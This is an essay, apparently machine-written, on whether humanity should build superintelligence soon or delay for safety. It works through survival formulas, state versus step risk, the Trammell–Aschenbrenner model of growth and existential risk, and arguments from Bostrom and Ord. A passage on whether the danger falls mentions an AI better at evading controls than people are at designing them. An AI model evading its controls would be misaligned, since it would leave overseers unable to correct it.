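# Speed, Safety and Extinction: Whether Humanity Needs a Safe and Early Transition to Superintelligence

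## What the question is and the terms it needs

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly every field of thought. Since the late 1990s, philosophers, economists and AI researchers have argued over whether humanity needs it to survive, and if so, how soon. Its builders might use it to cure disease and remove most of the dangers to humanity, including engineered plagues and nuclear war. They might also give it the wrong goals or lose control of it, and so cause human extinction. Some writers conclude that humanity can last only by building it, carefully and soon. Others think that humanity can do without it, or that almost any delay is worth accepting if it makes the attempt safer.

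The philosopher Nick Bostrom stated the first of these positions early and compactly in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), where he wrote that the way to minimise the overall risk seems to be "implementing superintelligence, with great care, as soon as possible". Taking great care takes time, so it conflicts with the aim of implementing superintelligence as soon as possible.

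### Superintelligence, the transition and catastrophe

Bostrom does not count the chess computer Deep Blue as a superintelligence, because it was good at only one thing. He also excludes the scientific community. It can do things that no single person could, but it is too loosely joined to count as one intellect, and it does worse than an individual at many tasks, such as holding a conversation. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a lower bar than superintelligence. It means AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work that people can do. The transition is the change from the present world to one with superintelligence or some comparably powerful technology.

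Older texts often use the term "singularity", but in different senses. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion", in which machines clever enough to improve themselves keep finding further improvements and leave human intelligence far behind. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, recounts that later authors renamed this the singularity. One of them, the writer Vernor Vinge, attributed the change to the creation of greater-than-human intelligence in *Technological Singularity* (1993). Bostrom reserved "singularity hypothesis" for the narrower possibility that the last stretch from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence takes days rather than years. The most useful sense is the broad one, a period of very rapid change once greater-than-human intelligence drives progress. A transition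 could happen without such a period if superintelligence arrived slowly.

Extinction means that no humans are left. Existential catastrophe is a wider category, and how wide it is affects the argument. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, included any outcome that would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". His list includes "technological arrest", in which people go on living but never develop much further. He wrote that without technology the chance of avoiding existential disaster would be nil, and explained that this is because his definition already counts a failure to develop technological civilisation as a disaster.

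If people would be content to stay at today's level of technology forever, that remark gives them no reason to want a transition. For them, the case for a transition has to rest on extinction or an equally bad loss. So it is better to use the term more strictly, to mean human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss of humanity's prospects.

### How risk adds up over time

The hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. Suppose it stays at 0.1 percent a year. The chance of getting through one year is 0.999, and the chance of getting through 1,000 years is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 0.37. The chance of a catastrophe within 1,000 years is therefore about 63 percent.

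The general formula is

S = exp(−H)

where S is the probability of survival and H is the cumulative risk, meaning the hazard rate added up over the whole period. With a constant rate, H is the rate times the number of years, here 0.001 × 1,000 = 1, and exp(−1) is about 0.37. When the rate changes, H is the area under its curve.

At a lower constant rate of 0.01 percent a year, the chance of catastrophe still reaches 63 percent, but after 10,000 years instead of 1,000. Any rate that stays above some fixed positive level, however low, makes H grow without limit and drives S to zero. But if the rate starts at 0.1 percent a year and halves every century, H never exceeds about 0.144, and the chance that the catastrophe *ever* happens is about 13 percent. The rate has to fall fast enough, because H still grows without limit if the rate shrinks only in inverse proportion to the time elapsed.

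Much of the debate therefore depends on whether the present is a time of perils, a temporary period in which humanity can destroy itself but has not yet made itself safe. If the danger is permanent, changing the speed of technology will not save humanity in the end.

Humans create almost all of the hazard at issue. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024), whose economic model uses the same survival formula, cites an estimate by Snyder-Beattie and colleagues that natural causes carry an extinction risk below one in 870,000 a year. Over 1,000 years that is at most roughly a tenth of a percent, so natural risks such as asteroids are not a reason to hurry.

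Estimates of the human-made part of the risk are much less certain. In 2002 Bostrom thought it would be misguided to put the probability of an existential disaster below 25 percent, but he called this a subjective opinion. The figure includes disasters that superintelligence itself might cause, so it doesn't measure how dangerous it is to wait.

### State risk and step risk

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) distinguished state risks from step risks, and both sides now rely on this distinction. A state risk comes from being in a certain condition and grows with the time spent there. A step risk, which some authors call a transition risk, comes from making a particular change, however long the change takes. *State vs. step risk*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, illustrates state risk with an asteroid. If nobody can deflect it, a collision by 2030 is more likely than a collision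 by 2029 because there is one more year in which it can happen. The entry's clearest example of a step risk is the arrival of advanced AI.

The same entry links state risks with nature and step risks with human activity, but nuclear weapons show that this holds only roughly. Before the first atomic test, some people worried that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere. That was a step risk, because it was over within moments. The arsenals that came afterwards are a state risk, since they endanger people for as long as they exist.

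Haste reduces a state risk if it shortens the stay in the dangerous condition. It does nothing in itself for a step risk, since humanity takes the step once whether it does so this year or next century. To see how the two combine, let h be the yearly background risk, T the number of years until the transition, and p the chance that the transition itself ends in catastrophe. If a successful transition also removes the background risk, then

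S = (1 − p) × exp(−hT)

As an illustration, if the background risk is 0.1 percent a year and the risk from the transition, p, is 10 percent, S is about 81 percent with the transition 100 years away and about 86 percent with it 50 years away. But if the earlier date leaves less time to prepare and p rises to 15 percent, S falls back to about 81 percent. The break-even value of p is about 14.4 percent, so bringing the transition forward by 50 years raises S only if it adds less than about 4.4 percentage points to p.

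Most of the disagreement about speed is over how large h and p are in that formula, and how much p depends on T. The formula also rests on the assumption that success makes the world permanently safe. If superintelligence created a lasting hazard, an early arrival would replace one state risk with another.

### Whose survival counts

S measures the survival of humanity, but some people think other things are also at stake. On the person-affecting view, as the term is used in this debate, only the interests of people who already exist count. The impersonal view also counts the people who would exist in the future if humanity survived. It can therefore justify decades of delay for a small improvement in the odds of survival, because so many lives depend on those odds. A long delay is harder to justify on the person-affecting view, because most people now alive would die during it, some of them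 from causes that superintelligence might have cured.

In his later work, Bostrom reaches different conclusions from the two standpoints and puts less emphasis on speed than "as soon as possible" suggests. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group summary of part of his 2014 book, reports that he judged faster progress in computer hardware to be probably bad from the impersonal standpoint, since it would bring machine intelligence sooner and with less understanding behind it. According to a critic cited in the summary, a large part of his reason was that he thought the state risks of the world before AI were low compared with the step risk of AI. From the person-affecting standpoint, speed still looked attractive to him, because advanced technology might save people who would otherwise die within the century. The summary adds a sensible qualification that once people now alive have a fair chance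 of very long lives, they too have a lot to lose from a catastrophe and should become more careful.

### The "safe and soon" claim

Written out as an argument, the claim that the transition should be both safe and soon has four premises:

1. Remaining at the present level of technology carries a lasting risk of catastrophe.
2. Only more advanced technology can bring that risk near zero.
3. The transition to such technology is itself dangerous.
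4. Preparation can make the transition less dangerous.

The lasting risk and the lack of any other remedy are reasons to hurry, while the danger of the transition and the value of preparation are reasons to take time. Because these four premises contain no quantities, a person can accept them all and still not know whether to aim for a transition in ten years or two hundred.

Their earliest advocates had a deadline in mind because they feared nanotechnology, machines built atom by atom that might copy themselves and consume the living world. Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute in 2000 to build safe AI. The year before, in *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (1999) wrote, "To avoid losing, we need to outrace nanotechnology." The plan proposed 2010 as the target date for a self-improving AI and called 2005 preferable. In a mailing-list message of March 1999, which den Otter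 (1999) quoted in *Re: Yudkowsky's AI (again)*, Yudkowsky put humanity's chances at 30 percent at most and expected nanotechnological war before 2015. Den Otter replied that some people might escape in a space vehicle.

The disagreement was already as sharp then as it has ever been. That July, den Otter called the plan to build a superintelligence and hope for its benevolence reckless to the point of being suicidal. In *Re: IA vs. AI*, Yudkowsky (1999) replied that he had used almost exactly those words about trying to stop or slow the singularity.

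Bostrom made a similar but less alarmed argument in 2003. If superintelligence is feasible, somebody will probably build it sooner or later, so humanity will have to take that risk anyway. A superintelligence that turned out well could then help with nanotechnology and other threats, whereas if nanotechnology came first, humanity would have to survive both. If each carries a 20 percent risk of catastrophe, the total risk is 36 percent when nanotechnology comes first. It is 20 percent when superintelligence comes first, provided that superintelligence removes the other danger completely. This is a reason to get superintelligence before nanotechnology, but it supports hurry only if nanotechnology is close. It was not close, and 2015 passed without the forecast nanotechnological war. A satirical post on the EA Forum, *Is rushing friendly AI our best hope of preventing grey goo*, has since used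 the failed forecasts to mock the habit of multiplying guessed probabilities by astronomical numbers of future lives.

These early texts also rely on an assumption missing from the four premises, that nobody can prevent superintelligence. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, which the Singularity Institute issued in 2001, Yudkowsky argued that even if most nations gave up AI, computing power would keep getting cheaper until a non-compliant state, then a faction, and finally a lone hacker could build it. In *Re: Keeping AI at bay*, Yudkowsky (2001) illustrated the point by comparing a certain 20 percent risk with a policy that has a 1 percent chance of removing all risk and a 99 percent chance of leaving a 60 percent risk. The average risk under that policy is 59.4 percent, and he thought that only an emotional intolerance of risk could make anyone choose it. The arithmetic is right, but the conclusion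 depends on the 1 percent figure. If a ban had a 70 percent chance of success, the average risk would be 18 percent, which is lower than the certain 20 percent.

Inevitability and need are separate grounds for accepting the transition to superintelligence, and someone who hopes to avoid it has to answer both. A world that could stay safe without superintelligence might still be unable to stop people from building it. Yudkowsky later came to reject the race as an excuse for haste. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* he wrote that the prospect of someone else getting there first feels very real to AI researchers, while the prospect of killing everyone by their own mistake feels much less real.

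The later positions in the debate disagree about different premises. Those who think faster technological progress lowers the risk of extinction accept that the present is dangerous and that technology is the remedy, but doubt that going faster makes the transition much more dangerous. Those who put safety before speed can accept all four premises. They think the yearly risk of waiting is small compared with the danger of the transition, so even a long delay adds relatively little risk. Anyone who thinks humanity can avoid the transition denies that only more advanced technology can make the world safe enough, or that staying at the present level of technology is so risky.

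The person-affecting case for speed depends little on the lasting risk to humanity, because ageing and disease will kill people now alive even without that risk. Its supporters weigh the danger of the transition against those deaths. Supporters of differential technological development (speeding up protective technologies and slowing down dangerous ones) agree that preparation helps, but they seek it more through the order of inventions than through the date of the transition. Advocates of pacing, which means deliberately limiting how fast the most capable AI improves without stopping permanently, think preparation helps most late, when researchers can study systems close to the ones they fear.

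## The view that reaching advanced technology sooner lowers the risk of extinction

Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that if the world is already dangerous, people who care only about long-term survival should usually want technology to advance faster. A world that stops developing still has nuclear weapons and the ability to engineer pathogens, but it never gets the inventions or wealth that might protect it from them. People who fear dangerous technology usually want it later or not at all, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner think is often a mistake.

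Aschenbrenner drafted *Existential Risk and Growth* as a summer research fellow in Oxford, with Trammell supervising. In *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, posted as leopold (2019), he asked for comments on a model in which danger grew with the quantity of consumer goods produced. He and Trammell later rewrote the paper together. Their December 2024 version, which sets out the argument most fully, makes danger depend on technology itself. The December 2025 and January 2026 versions add an important qualification to the argument.

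### Time spent at each level of technology

The simplest model in the 2024 paper treats the state of technology as a single number, A, which keeps rising. Each level of A has its own hazard rate, h(A), which reflects all the dangers and protections present at that level. A higher level can be more or less dangerous than the last, because when many people can engineer pathogens, people may also be able to detect new diseases early and develop vaccines quickly. The hazard rate depends only on A, not on how fast A is rising.

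The cumulative risk, H, is then the hazard at each level times the time spent there, added up over all the levels. Fifty years at 0.1 percent a year and twenty years at 0.3 percent contribute 0.05 and 0.06 to H. If the world moves through both levels twice as fast, these contributions fall to 0.025 and 0.03. The world still passes through the more dangerous level, but it spends ten years there instead of twenty.

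Trammell and Aschenbrenner make this exact by changing the variable of integration from time to technology:

H = ∫ h(A(t)) dt = ∫ h(A) × 1/v(A) dA

Here v(A) is the speed of progress, dA/dt, when technology is at level A. The left integral adds up the hazard over time, and the right integral does so over levels of technology. A small advance dA takes dA/v(A) years, so the speed appears in the denominator. The two integrals are equal because technology passes through every level exactly once. Raising the speed at any level reduces that level's contribution to H without changing the contribution of any other level.

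An acceleration can therefore raise the hazard next year and still lower the chance that a catastrophe ever happens. People living through it see the dangerous technologies arrive sooner, but they do not see that the same technologies would have arrived anyway and that the world would have spent longer exposed to them. The gain in technology has to last, however. If a boom lifts technology for a decade and the world then falls back to its old path, it has spent ten years at the higher level instead of ten years at the lower one, and H rises if the higher level is riskier.

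When the hazard does not fall toward zero fast enough, H is infinite and catastrophe is certain. A temporary acceleration then makes no difference to the chance of survival, which stays at zero, but a permanent acceleration might raise it. For example, if the hazard is 1/A and A grows in proportion to time, the hazard falls only as 1/t and H grows without limit. If growth accelerates so that A rises as the square of time, the hazard falls as 1/t², H is finite, and humanity has some chance of survival.

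In the opposite case, permanent stagnation, technology and the hazard both stay at one level forever, which makes catastrophe certain even if that hazard is fairly low. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The hazard might be much lower than it is now, but humanity would have to survive the nuclear standoffs and the century's other dangers again. If the century kept repeating, one of the repeats would presumably end in catastrophe.

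Extinction under stagnation is certain only in the sense that it happens eventually. At a constant hazard of 0.01 percent a year, it takes 10,000 years on average. The model scores a civilisation that lasts 10,000 years the same as one that ends next week, because neither survives indefinitely. This weakens the argument against stagnation for anyone who values the years before extinction.

### What doubling the speed is worth

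If humanity faces a 0.2 percent chance of catastrophe each year for 100 years before it reaches a technology that makes humanity safe, the total chance of catastrophe is 18.1 percent. If progress is twice as fast, the dangerous period lasts 50 years and the total chance is 9.5 percent.

If both paths also carry a step risk of 10 percent, the chance of survival is about 73.7 percent on the slow path and 81.4 percent on the fast one. If moving faster raises the step risk, the fast path remains safer only if that risk stays below about 18.6 percent, nearly double the original figure.

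The result depends on the hazard of waiting. If that hazard is 0.02 percent a year instead of 0.2 percent, doubling the speed lowers the risk of extinction by only about one percentage point, and the fast path loses its advantage once the step risk rises from 10 percent to 10.9 percent. Estimates of the present hazard differ by more than a factor of ten, so the same calculation can favor either a race or a long delay.

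### Why richer societies might buy more safety

Nothing so far gives a reason to expect that advanced technology will be safe. If technology has made the world more dangerous up to now, then speeding it up is a bet that the trend will reverse. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge this, and they add policy to the model to explain why the trend might reverse.

In the fuller model, A is also the most that people could consume. They actually consume C = A × x, where x is the share of possible consumption that they keep. The rest, 1 − x, is what they give up for safety, either by paying for things like pandemic detection or by forgoing profitable but risky methods of production. The hazard rate is

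h = constant × A^α × x^β

The exponent α is positive, so if policy stays the same, better technology brings more danger. The exponent β measures how strongly sacrifices reduce the danger. In the model, β must be greater than α. It must also be greater than 1, so that each further sacrifice reduces the danger by less than the last.

With α = 1 and β = 2, the values in the paper's simulation, a doubling of technology doubles the hazard if x stays at 1. If people instead put the whole gain into safety, x falls to 0.5, consumption stays the same, and the hazard is 2 × 0.25, or half its old level. If they split the gain and set x at 0.7, they consume 40 percent more, and the hazard is 2 × 0.49, slightly below its old level. Whenever β is greater than α, progress makes it possible to be both richer and safer. If β were no greater than α, people could keep the hazard down only by letting consumption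 shrink toward zero.

Whether people take the safer option depends on how they value it. The model has a planner who weighs consumption now against the value of civilisation's future, and who discounts that future like an ordinary economic decision-maker. A poor society gains a lot from extra consumption and has a less valuable future to protect, so it adopts risky technologies as they arrive and sacrifices nothing. As it grows richer, an extra unit of consumption matters less and the future is worth more. At some point the planner starts to buy safety, and from then on the hazard satisfies

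h = C^(1−γ) / (β × V)

where V is the value of the future and γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its appeal. With γ = 1.5, a fourfold rise in consumption halves the hazard even if V stays the same.

The hazard rate therefore rises and then falls. Economists call this shape a Kuznets curve, and some have used it to describe pollution, which tends to increase as a country industrialises and fall once its people are rich enough to care about it. The curve gives an economic reason to think that humanity is in a time of perils, when it is rich enough to destroy itself but not yet rich enough to pay much for safety.

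Whether the hazard falls fast enough depends on γ. If γ is greater than 1, the hazard eventually falls exponentially, H is finite, and humanity has a chance of lasting. If γ equals 1, the hazard shrinks only as 1/t, which is too slow to keep H finite. If γ is less than 1, the hazard settles at a positive level. Macroeconomists' usual estimates of γ are above 1, which supports the paper's argument. But those estimates come from choices such as how much to save or how many hours to work, and it is a large assumption that they also apply to the survival of the species.

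In the simulation, year 0 is 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible, and year 75 is the present. Technology grows by 2 percent a year. The hazard is 0.1 percent a year today and rises for about another 25 years before falling. The chance of surviving indefinitely from the present onward is about 65 percent. These figures illustrate the mechanism and are not a forecast, because Trammell and Aschenbrenner chose some of the parameters to match a much-cited hazard estimate and to make the curve easy to see.

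The long-run results of this simulation are less reassuring than "growth makes us safe" suggests. By the paper's formulas, the hazard eventually falls by only about 0.4 percent a year, so it takes about 170 years to halve. Consumption grows by 0.8 percent a year while technology grows by 2 percent, so people consume a shrinking share of what they could. Growth also has to stay very fast. With these parameters, catastrophe would again be certain if technology switched from exponential growth to growing as the fourth power of time, even though technology would never stop improving.

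Policy strengthens the case for speed in two ways. Acceleration brings forward the years in which people are rich enough to be careful, and it can also make them more careful immediately, because a better future is more worth protecting. Even so, the benefit of a modest acceleration is small. In one calculation, a ten-year leap in technology today raises the chance of survival by about 0.7 percentage points, so a leap that also added a step risk of 1.1 percent would not improve the chance of survival.

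### Safety that does not keep pace

Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample to their own result. The hazard is still A × x, the product of technology and policy, but x now falls over time as 1/(1 + t)² regardless of technology. Technology grows as (1 + t) to some power. If the power is 0.5, the cumulative risk H is 2 and the chance of survival is about 13.5 percent. If faster progress raises the power to 1.5, H is infinite and the chance of survival is zero. Complete stagnation gives the best chance of survival here, 37 percent, because holding A at 1 limits the cumulative risk to 1.

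In this case, acceleration brings the dangers forward but not the protections. It may not speed up treaties, for example, or research that needs years of thought more than it needs money or computers. In the discussion under leopold's post, a reader raised a version of this worry about AI, citing Yudkowsky's argument that many people can work in parallel more easily on an unsafe AGI than on a safe one, so general growth helps the unsafe project more.

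The paper acknowledges that its main result covers only a perfectly balanced acceleration, in which everything that affects the hazard speeds up equally. Speeding up vaccines while discouraging the tools for engineering pathogens may well do more good than changing the overall pace. The restriction to balanced acceleration is serious for AI. A company that makes its models more capable does not speed up treaties, courts and safety research by the same amount, so the theorem does not support what it is doing.

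The benefits of wealth may also come too late. Another reader in the same discussion observed that if AI arrives within 50 to 100 years, the long-term gains that are supposed to outweigh the short-term danger will never come. In the 2024 simulation, the hazard rises for the next 25 years, and a transition in that period would happen before the planner had spent anything on safety.

### The danger of the experiments themselves

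The models so far contain only state risk and leave out step risks, such as the danger of a laboratory experiment whose outcome nobody can predict. Bostrom has compared invention to drawing balls from an urn that may contain a black one, which destroys the civilisation that draws it. Drawing faster reaches the black ball sooner but does not change whether it is there. The reader who brought up AGI also asked Aschenbrenner about the urn, and likened the question to whether a person gets less wet by running through the rain. Running helps if the drops are falling, but if they hang motionless in the air, the runner hits the same number at any speed.

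Trammell agreed in a 2020 reply that the model left out experiments that might go wrong. But he guessed that most of the present hazard came from things that already exist, such as nuclear stockpiles. He suggested that if the hazard were 1 percent a century, halting growth might lower it to 0.8 percent.

The 2024 paper adds the danger of experiments by making the hazard also depend on the speed of progress, v, through a factor v^ζ. Without policy, each level of technology then contributes to H in proportion to v^(ζ−1), because higher speed raises the hazard per year but reduces the number of years. If ζ = 1, as in the economist Charles Jones's models of risky growth, the two effects cancel and speed makes no difference. Doubling the speed cuts H by about 29 percent if ζ = 0.5 and raises it by about 41 percent if ζ = 1.5.

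Nobody has measured ζ. A value above 1 means that running ten experiments at once is more dangerous than running the same ten one after another. That seems quite plausible for AI, since a slower sequence lets people learn from each system before they build the next.

Policy can make faster development the safer choice again, but only with some kinds of safety measure. Monitoring wastewater for new diseases protects against every biological experiment under way, so running many experiments during one period of monitoring is cheaper than spreading them over two. Protective equipment offers no such saving, because every laboratory needs its own. Trammell and Aschenbrenner concede that their formula exaggerates the saving from shared measures like monitoring, and they do not settle whether speed raises or lowers step risk.

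In the December 2025 version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner combine the two dangers and look for the growth rate that minimises the total. They report in the abstract that this rate is "typically positive and may easily be high". The business newsletter 2PM's *Strategy* (2026) quotes their reasoning from the paper. If the hazard rises more than proportionally with the rate of experiment, faster growth increases step risk, and the safest growth rate can be finite. But as long as there is any state risk, the safest rate is above zero.

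For example, suppose that at today's speed, the state risk of the whole dangerous period is 0.2 and the step risk is 0.05. Whenever the speed doubles, the state risk halves and, with ζ = 2, the step risk doubles.

| Speed compared with today | State risk | Step risk | Cumulative risk | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 0.4 | 0.025 | 0.425 | 34.6% |
| Same | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 22.1% |
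| Double | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 18.1% |
| Four times | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 22.1% |
| Eight times | 0.025 | 0.4 | 0.425 | 34.6% |

Doubling today's pace is safest here, and quadrupling it is no safer than keeping it unchanged. Up to double the pace, going faster gives people both more consumption and less risk. Beyond that, they have to accept more risk to get more consumption.

However, the safest rate of growth, though positive, may be slower than today's. If the step risk in the example is 0.8 at today's speed instead of 0.05, the safest speed is half of today's. At that speed the chance of catastrophe is 55 percent, compared with 63 percent at today's. The finding that zero growth is never the safe option therefore does not count against a pace between zero and today's. 2PM takes that finding to refute the case for slowing down, but most people who want to slow AI down are not proposing zero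 growth forever.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, November 2026) borrows from the latest version of the paper the distinction between risk that accrues with time and risk that accrues with progress, and applies it to a laboratory building ever stronger AI. Operating the current system is a state risk, and advancing to a stronger one is a step risk. Slowing down adds months of state risk, so delay is worthwhile only if the laboratory learns something from it that makes later systems safer. The state risk in Gan's model comes from AI rather than from nuclear weapons or pathogens, which means that waiting carries its own risk in a world that already has advanced AI.

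### Whether the dangerous period ends

The argument for speed depends on advanced technology eventually making the world safer. The philosopher David Thorstad has objected that believers in a time of perils assert it without much support. Trammell and Aschenbrenner agree that this has mostly been true, and they offer the rise-and-fall curve as the missing defence.

Thorstad had already examined the curve in Aschenbrenner's early draft. According to *Summary*, a digest of his paper *High Risk, Low Reward*, he considered it the best available argument for the time of perils but still inadequate. The draft attributed the danger to consumption, whereas the most worrying risks plausibly come from the growth of technology. If so, a richer society's willingness to consume less may not reduce them.

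The authors believe that the newer model survives this criticism, and they are partly right, because the hazard now rises directly with technology and sacrifices include spending on protection as well as forgone goods. But the model still assumes that β is greater than α, so that spending can always outpace the danger. That is easy to believe for an asteroid or a leaking reactor, but much less obvious for a pathogen that a small group could make at home, or for an AI that is better at evading controls than people are at designing them.

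The paper assumes that β is greater than α because humanity would otherwise be doomed at any speed, making the case irrelevant to the choice of speed. This is a reason to plan as if spending on safety can prevent catastrophe, but it is not evidence that it can. The doomed case is also not quite irrelevant, because speed can still change how long humanity lasts. The paper itself notes that when catastrophe is certain because γ is below 1, acceleration can shorten civilisation's life expectancy by replacing a low hazard with a higher one.

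A little historical evidence supports the authors. Three centuries ago nobody spent anything on preventing human extinction, since hardly anyone had the concept. By 2020, the world was spending about $100 million a year specifically on reducing existential risk, according to an estimate they cite by the philosopher Toby Ord. They think the true sacrifice was much larger, because regulation also costs money and many safety measures have other purposes. This rise in spending fits the theory, but $100 million is a tiny sum for the whole world, and the dangers grew over the same period.

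*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reaches a less favourable result because it assumes that faster science adds a year to the time of perils by making it begin sooner. A programme that advances science by a year then lowers extinction risk only if it also permanently cuts the annual risk by about 2 percent. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, acceleration also brings the end of the perils forward. Whether faster science lengthens or shortens the time in danger therefore depends on whether science is what ends the danger.

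Even if advanced technology eventually makes humanity safer, getting there may be more dangerous than halting growth for a long time. A commenter on the forum post *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to x risk and growth* pictured humanity at the foot of a risk mountain, where stagnation might be better than climbing if the present hazard is low and the peak is very high. The reply has to be that stagnation is eventually fatal, as it is in the model the post discusses, but that could take a very long time. In Trammell's example of a world that halts growth and faces a 0.8 percent risk of catastrophe per century, the cumulative risk would take about 2,800 years to reach 20 percent. Ord estimated roughly that much risk for the present century alone, mostly from technologies still to come. Someone who wants humanity to last for millions of years may still prefer to keep developing technology. For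 someone thinking about the next thousand years, halting growth looks safer, provided that anyone could actually sustain the halt.

### Rivalry and failures of policy

The part of the argument that relies on wealth needs somebody to act on it. In the model, a single planner weighs everyone's interests and chooses x for the whole world. The researcher Carl Shulman objected to Aschenbrenner's draft that this was "assuming away approximately all of the problem". Another reader quoted his comment under leopold's post.

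Shulman argued that such a planner would spend nothing on nuclear war, so a world run by the planner would have no nuclear arsenals. It would also have prepared properly for COVID-19 after the warning of SARS, and no company or country would feel pressure to take risks with AI to stay ahead. Real states build dangerous weapons because they fear defeat by other states, and getting richer does not remove that fear. Even the largest country is only a small part of the world, so it gets only a small part of the benefit of making the world safer. Shulman thought that if these problems were solved, the world could already have high consumption and very low risk.

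I find it useful to separate two failures that Shulman's objection combines.

A government that gives too little weight to survival will spend too little on safety, but it will still spend more as it grows richer. By the paper's formulas, with the simulation's parameters, a planner who counted only a fifth of the value of survival would eventually accept a hazard about 3.6 times as high. The hazard would peak later and at a higher level, but it would still fall. Hazard from rivalry between states may not fall at all. If fear of other states keeps the risk of an all-out war at 0.05 percent a year however rich everyone becomes, H grows without limit, and faster growth cannot save humanity unless it also changes the rivalry.

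Governments seem to undervalue safety. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley argue that standard cost-benefit analysis justifies much more spending on prevention, even without special concern for the far future. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite this work as evidence that policy is far from optimal, and they accept that bad enough policy could reduce or reverse the benefit of acceleration. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) describes such a case, a world run by transformative AI that does nothing to mitigate existential risk. Faster growth raises the extinction hazard there, as it does at first in the rise-and-fall model, but without mitigation nothing brings the hazard back down.

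Rivalry itself has had less formal study. *Existential Risk and Growth in AI Races* (Currie 2026, draft) models competitors who decide for themselves how much risk to run. If racing makes them richer, they eventually become rich enough to stop, so part of the wealth argument holds even without a world planner. But the outcome is often still worse than the one a planner would choose. Trust between the competitors improves the outcome, as does a large lead, which can let the front-runner take full precautions and still win. Faster growth for everyone provides neither trust nor a large lead, and competitors may reach the dangerous step before they are rich enough to stop.

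Some enthusiasts for rapid AI development nevertheless cite the paper as support. The newsletter post *AI acceleration*, whose subtitle calls acceleration the solution to AI risk, uses it to support the view that progress creates wealthy societies able to deal with new threats. But the paper's authors say their argument is not a case against regulating risky technologies, since much of the benefit of growth in their model comes from bringing strict regulation sooner. A government that followed the model would welcome general economic growth but would also be ready to restrict particular technologies, including AI, even if this considerably reduced consumption.

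## The view that safety matters more than speed

Trammell and Aschenbrenner judge a change in speed by whether it makes humanity more likely to survive permanently. They give no weight to reaching a prosperous future early, although most people would count that as a benefit. Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) gave the best-known reason for ignoring this benefit. He thought arriving early was enormously valuable, but that even a tiny improvement in the odds of survival was worth more.

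### What a second of delay costs

Bostrom first estimated how many lives are lost through delay. An advanced civilisation could spread through the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxy clusters that contains the Milky Way, and use its stars to support happy lives. Until then, the stars' energy is wasted. He estimated that the supercluster has about 10¹³ stars and that each could power 10⁴² computing operations a second, for a total of 10⁵⁵. A human brain performs perhaps 10¹⁷ operations a second, so the supercluster could run about 10³⁸ simulated people at a time. If each lives for a century, a century of delay means 10³⁸ fewer lives. A century has about three billion seconds, so the loss is close to 10²⁹ lives a second.

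Bostrom also gave a lower figure for readers who doubt that a person could exist on a computer. If ten billion biological humans lived around each star, the loss would still be more than ten trillion lives for each second of delay.

This looks like an argument for the greatest possible haste. But galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay that people can realistically cause or prevent lasts years or decades. Suppose that the settled future would last L years and be equally good throughout, and that humanity's chance of reaching it is S. A delay of D years that raises the chance by ΔS breaks even when

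(S + ΔS) × (L − D) = S × L, or D = L × ΔS / (S + ΔS)

If L is a billion years and ΔS is one percentage point, D is at least ten million years, or about 12 million if S starts at 81 percent. This is why, as Bostrom claimed, reducing existential risk by one percentage point can be worth a delay of over ten million years. By the same calculation, a century of delay is worthwhile if it raises the chance of survival by as little as one part in ten million. Bostrom concluded that a utilitarian who wants as many good lives as possible can follow a simpler rule, "Minimize existential risk!"

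Someone who accepts the rule in *Astronomical Waste* can still want speed, but only as a means to safety. In the same year, Bostrom recommended superintelligence "as soon as possible" because he thought that would lower the overall risk.

Ten million years is also not a practical waiting time, because the calculation leaves out the danger of waiting. Suppose a delay would raise the chance of a safe transition from 80 to 81 percent. A background risk of 0.1 percent a year would cancel that gain after about 12 years, and a risk of 0.01 percent a year would cancel it after about 124. Even if natural disasters were the only danger, at the upper limit of one in 870,000 a year, the gain would last only about 11,000 years. Discounting the future also shortens the delay that the gain can justify. Bostrom says his conclusion can hold with some discounting, but the rate would have to be tiny. At 1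 percent a year, the extra percentage point justifies a delay of about 15 months.

The argument also needs the impersonal view, because nearly all the lives in Bostrom's total belong to people who do not exist yet. He estimated that each of the six billion people then alive would lose about 40 years of life in a sudden extinction. Reducing the risk by one percentage point would therefore save each person about five months on average, which would not justify a delay of ten million years. Counting only people already alive, Bostrom put the harm from extinction in the same range as that from poverty, hunger and disease. The loss is much greater if people now alive might live long enough to enjoy a future in which space has been settled, but then they also have a strong reason to want that future soon.

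### If the end of humanity moves too

Bostrom treats delay as a loss, though a small one compared with extinction. Toby Ord has questioned whether it is always a loss. In *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), an essay on the website of the research organisation Forethought, he imagines a burst of progress that puts science, the economy, institutions and morals permanently one year ahead of schedule. The usual view is that this makes every later year better, because life generally improves over time.

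Ord notes that humanity's history will eventually end. If something outside human control fixes the date, such as the death of the sun, advancing progress by a year replaces a year at today's quality of life with one at the final quality, which may be far higher. But progress might itself cause the end, for example through a weapon that destroys humanity soon after somebody discovers how to make it. In that case, the end also comes a year sooner, and people live through the same history with one year missing. Ord compares this to skipping an early song on an album that keeps getting better.

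In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, Ord measures the value of such a change by the area between two curves of how well humanity is doing over time. For a one-year advance, this comes to

gain = (1 − m) × final quality − present quality

where m is the number of years by which the end moves forward. If life at the end is three times as good as now, the gain is two present-day years when m is 0, and the loss is one present-day year when m is 1. The break-even point is an end that comes eight months sooner.

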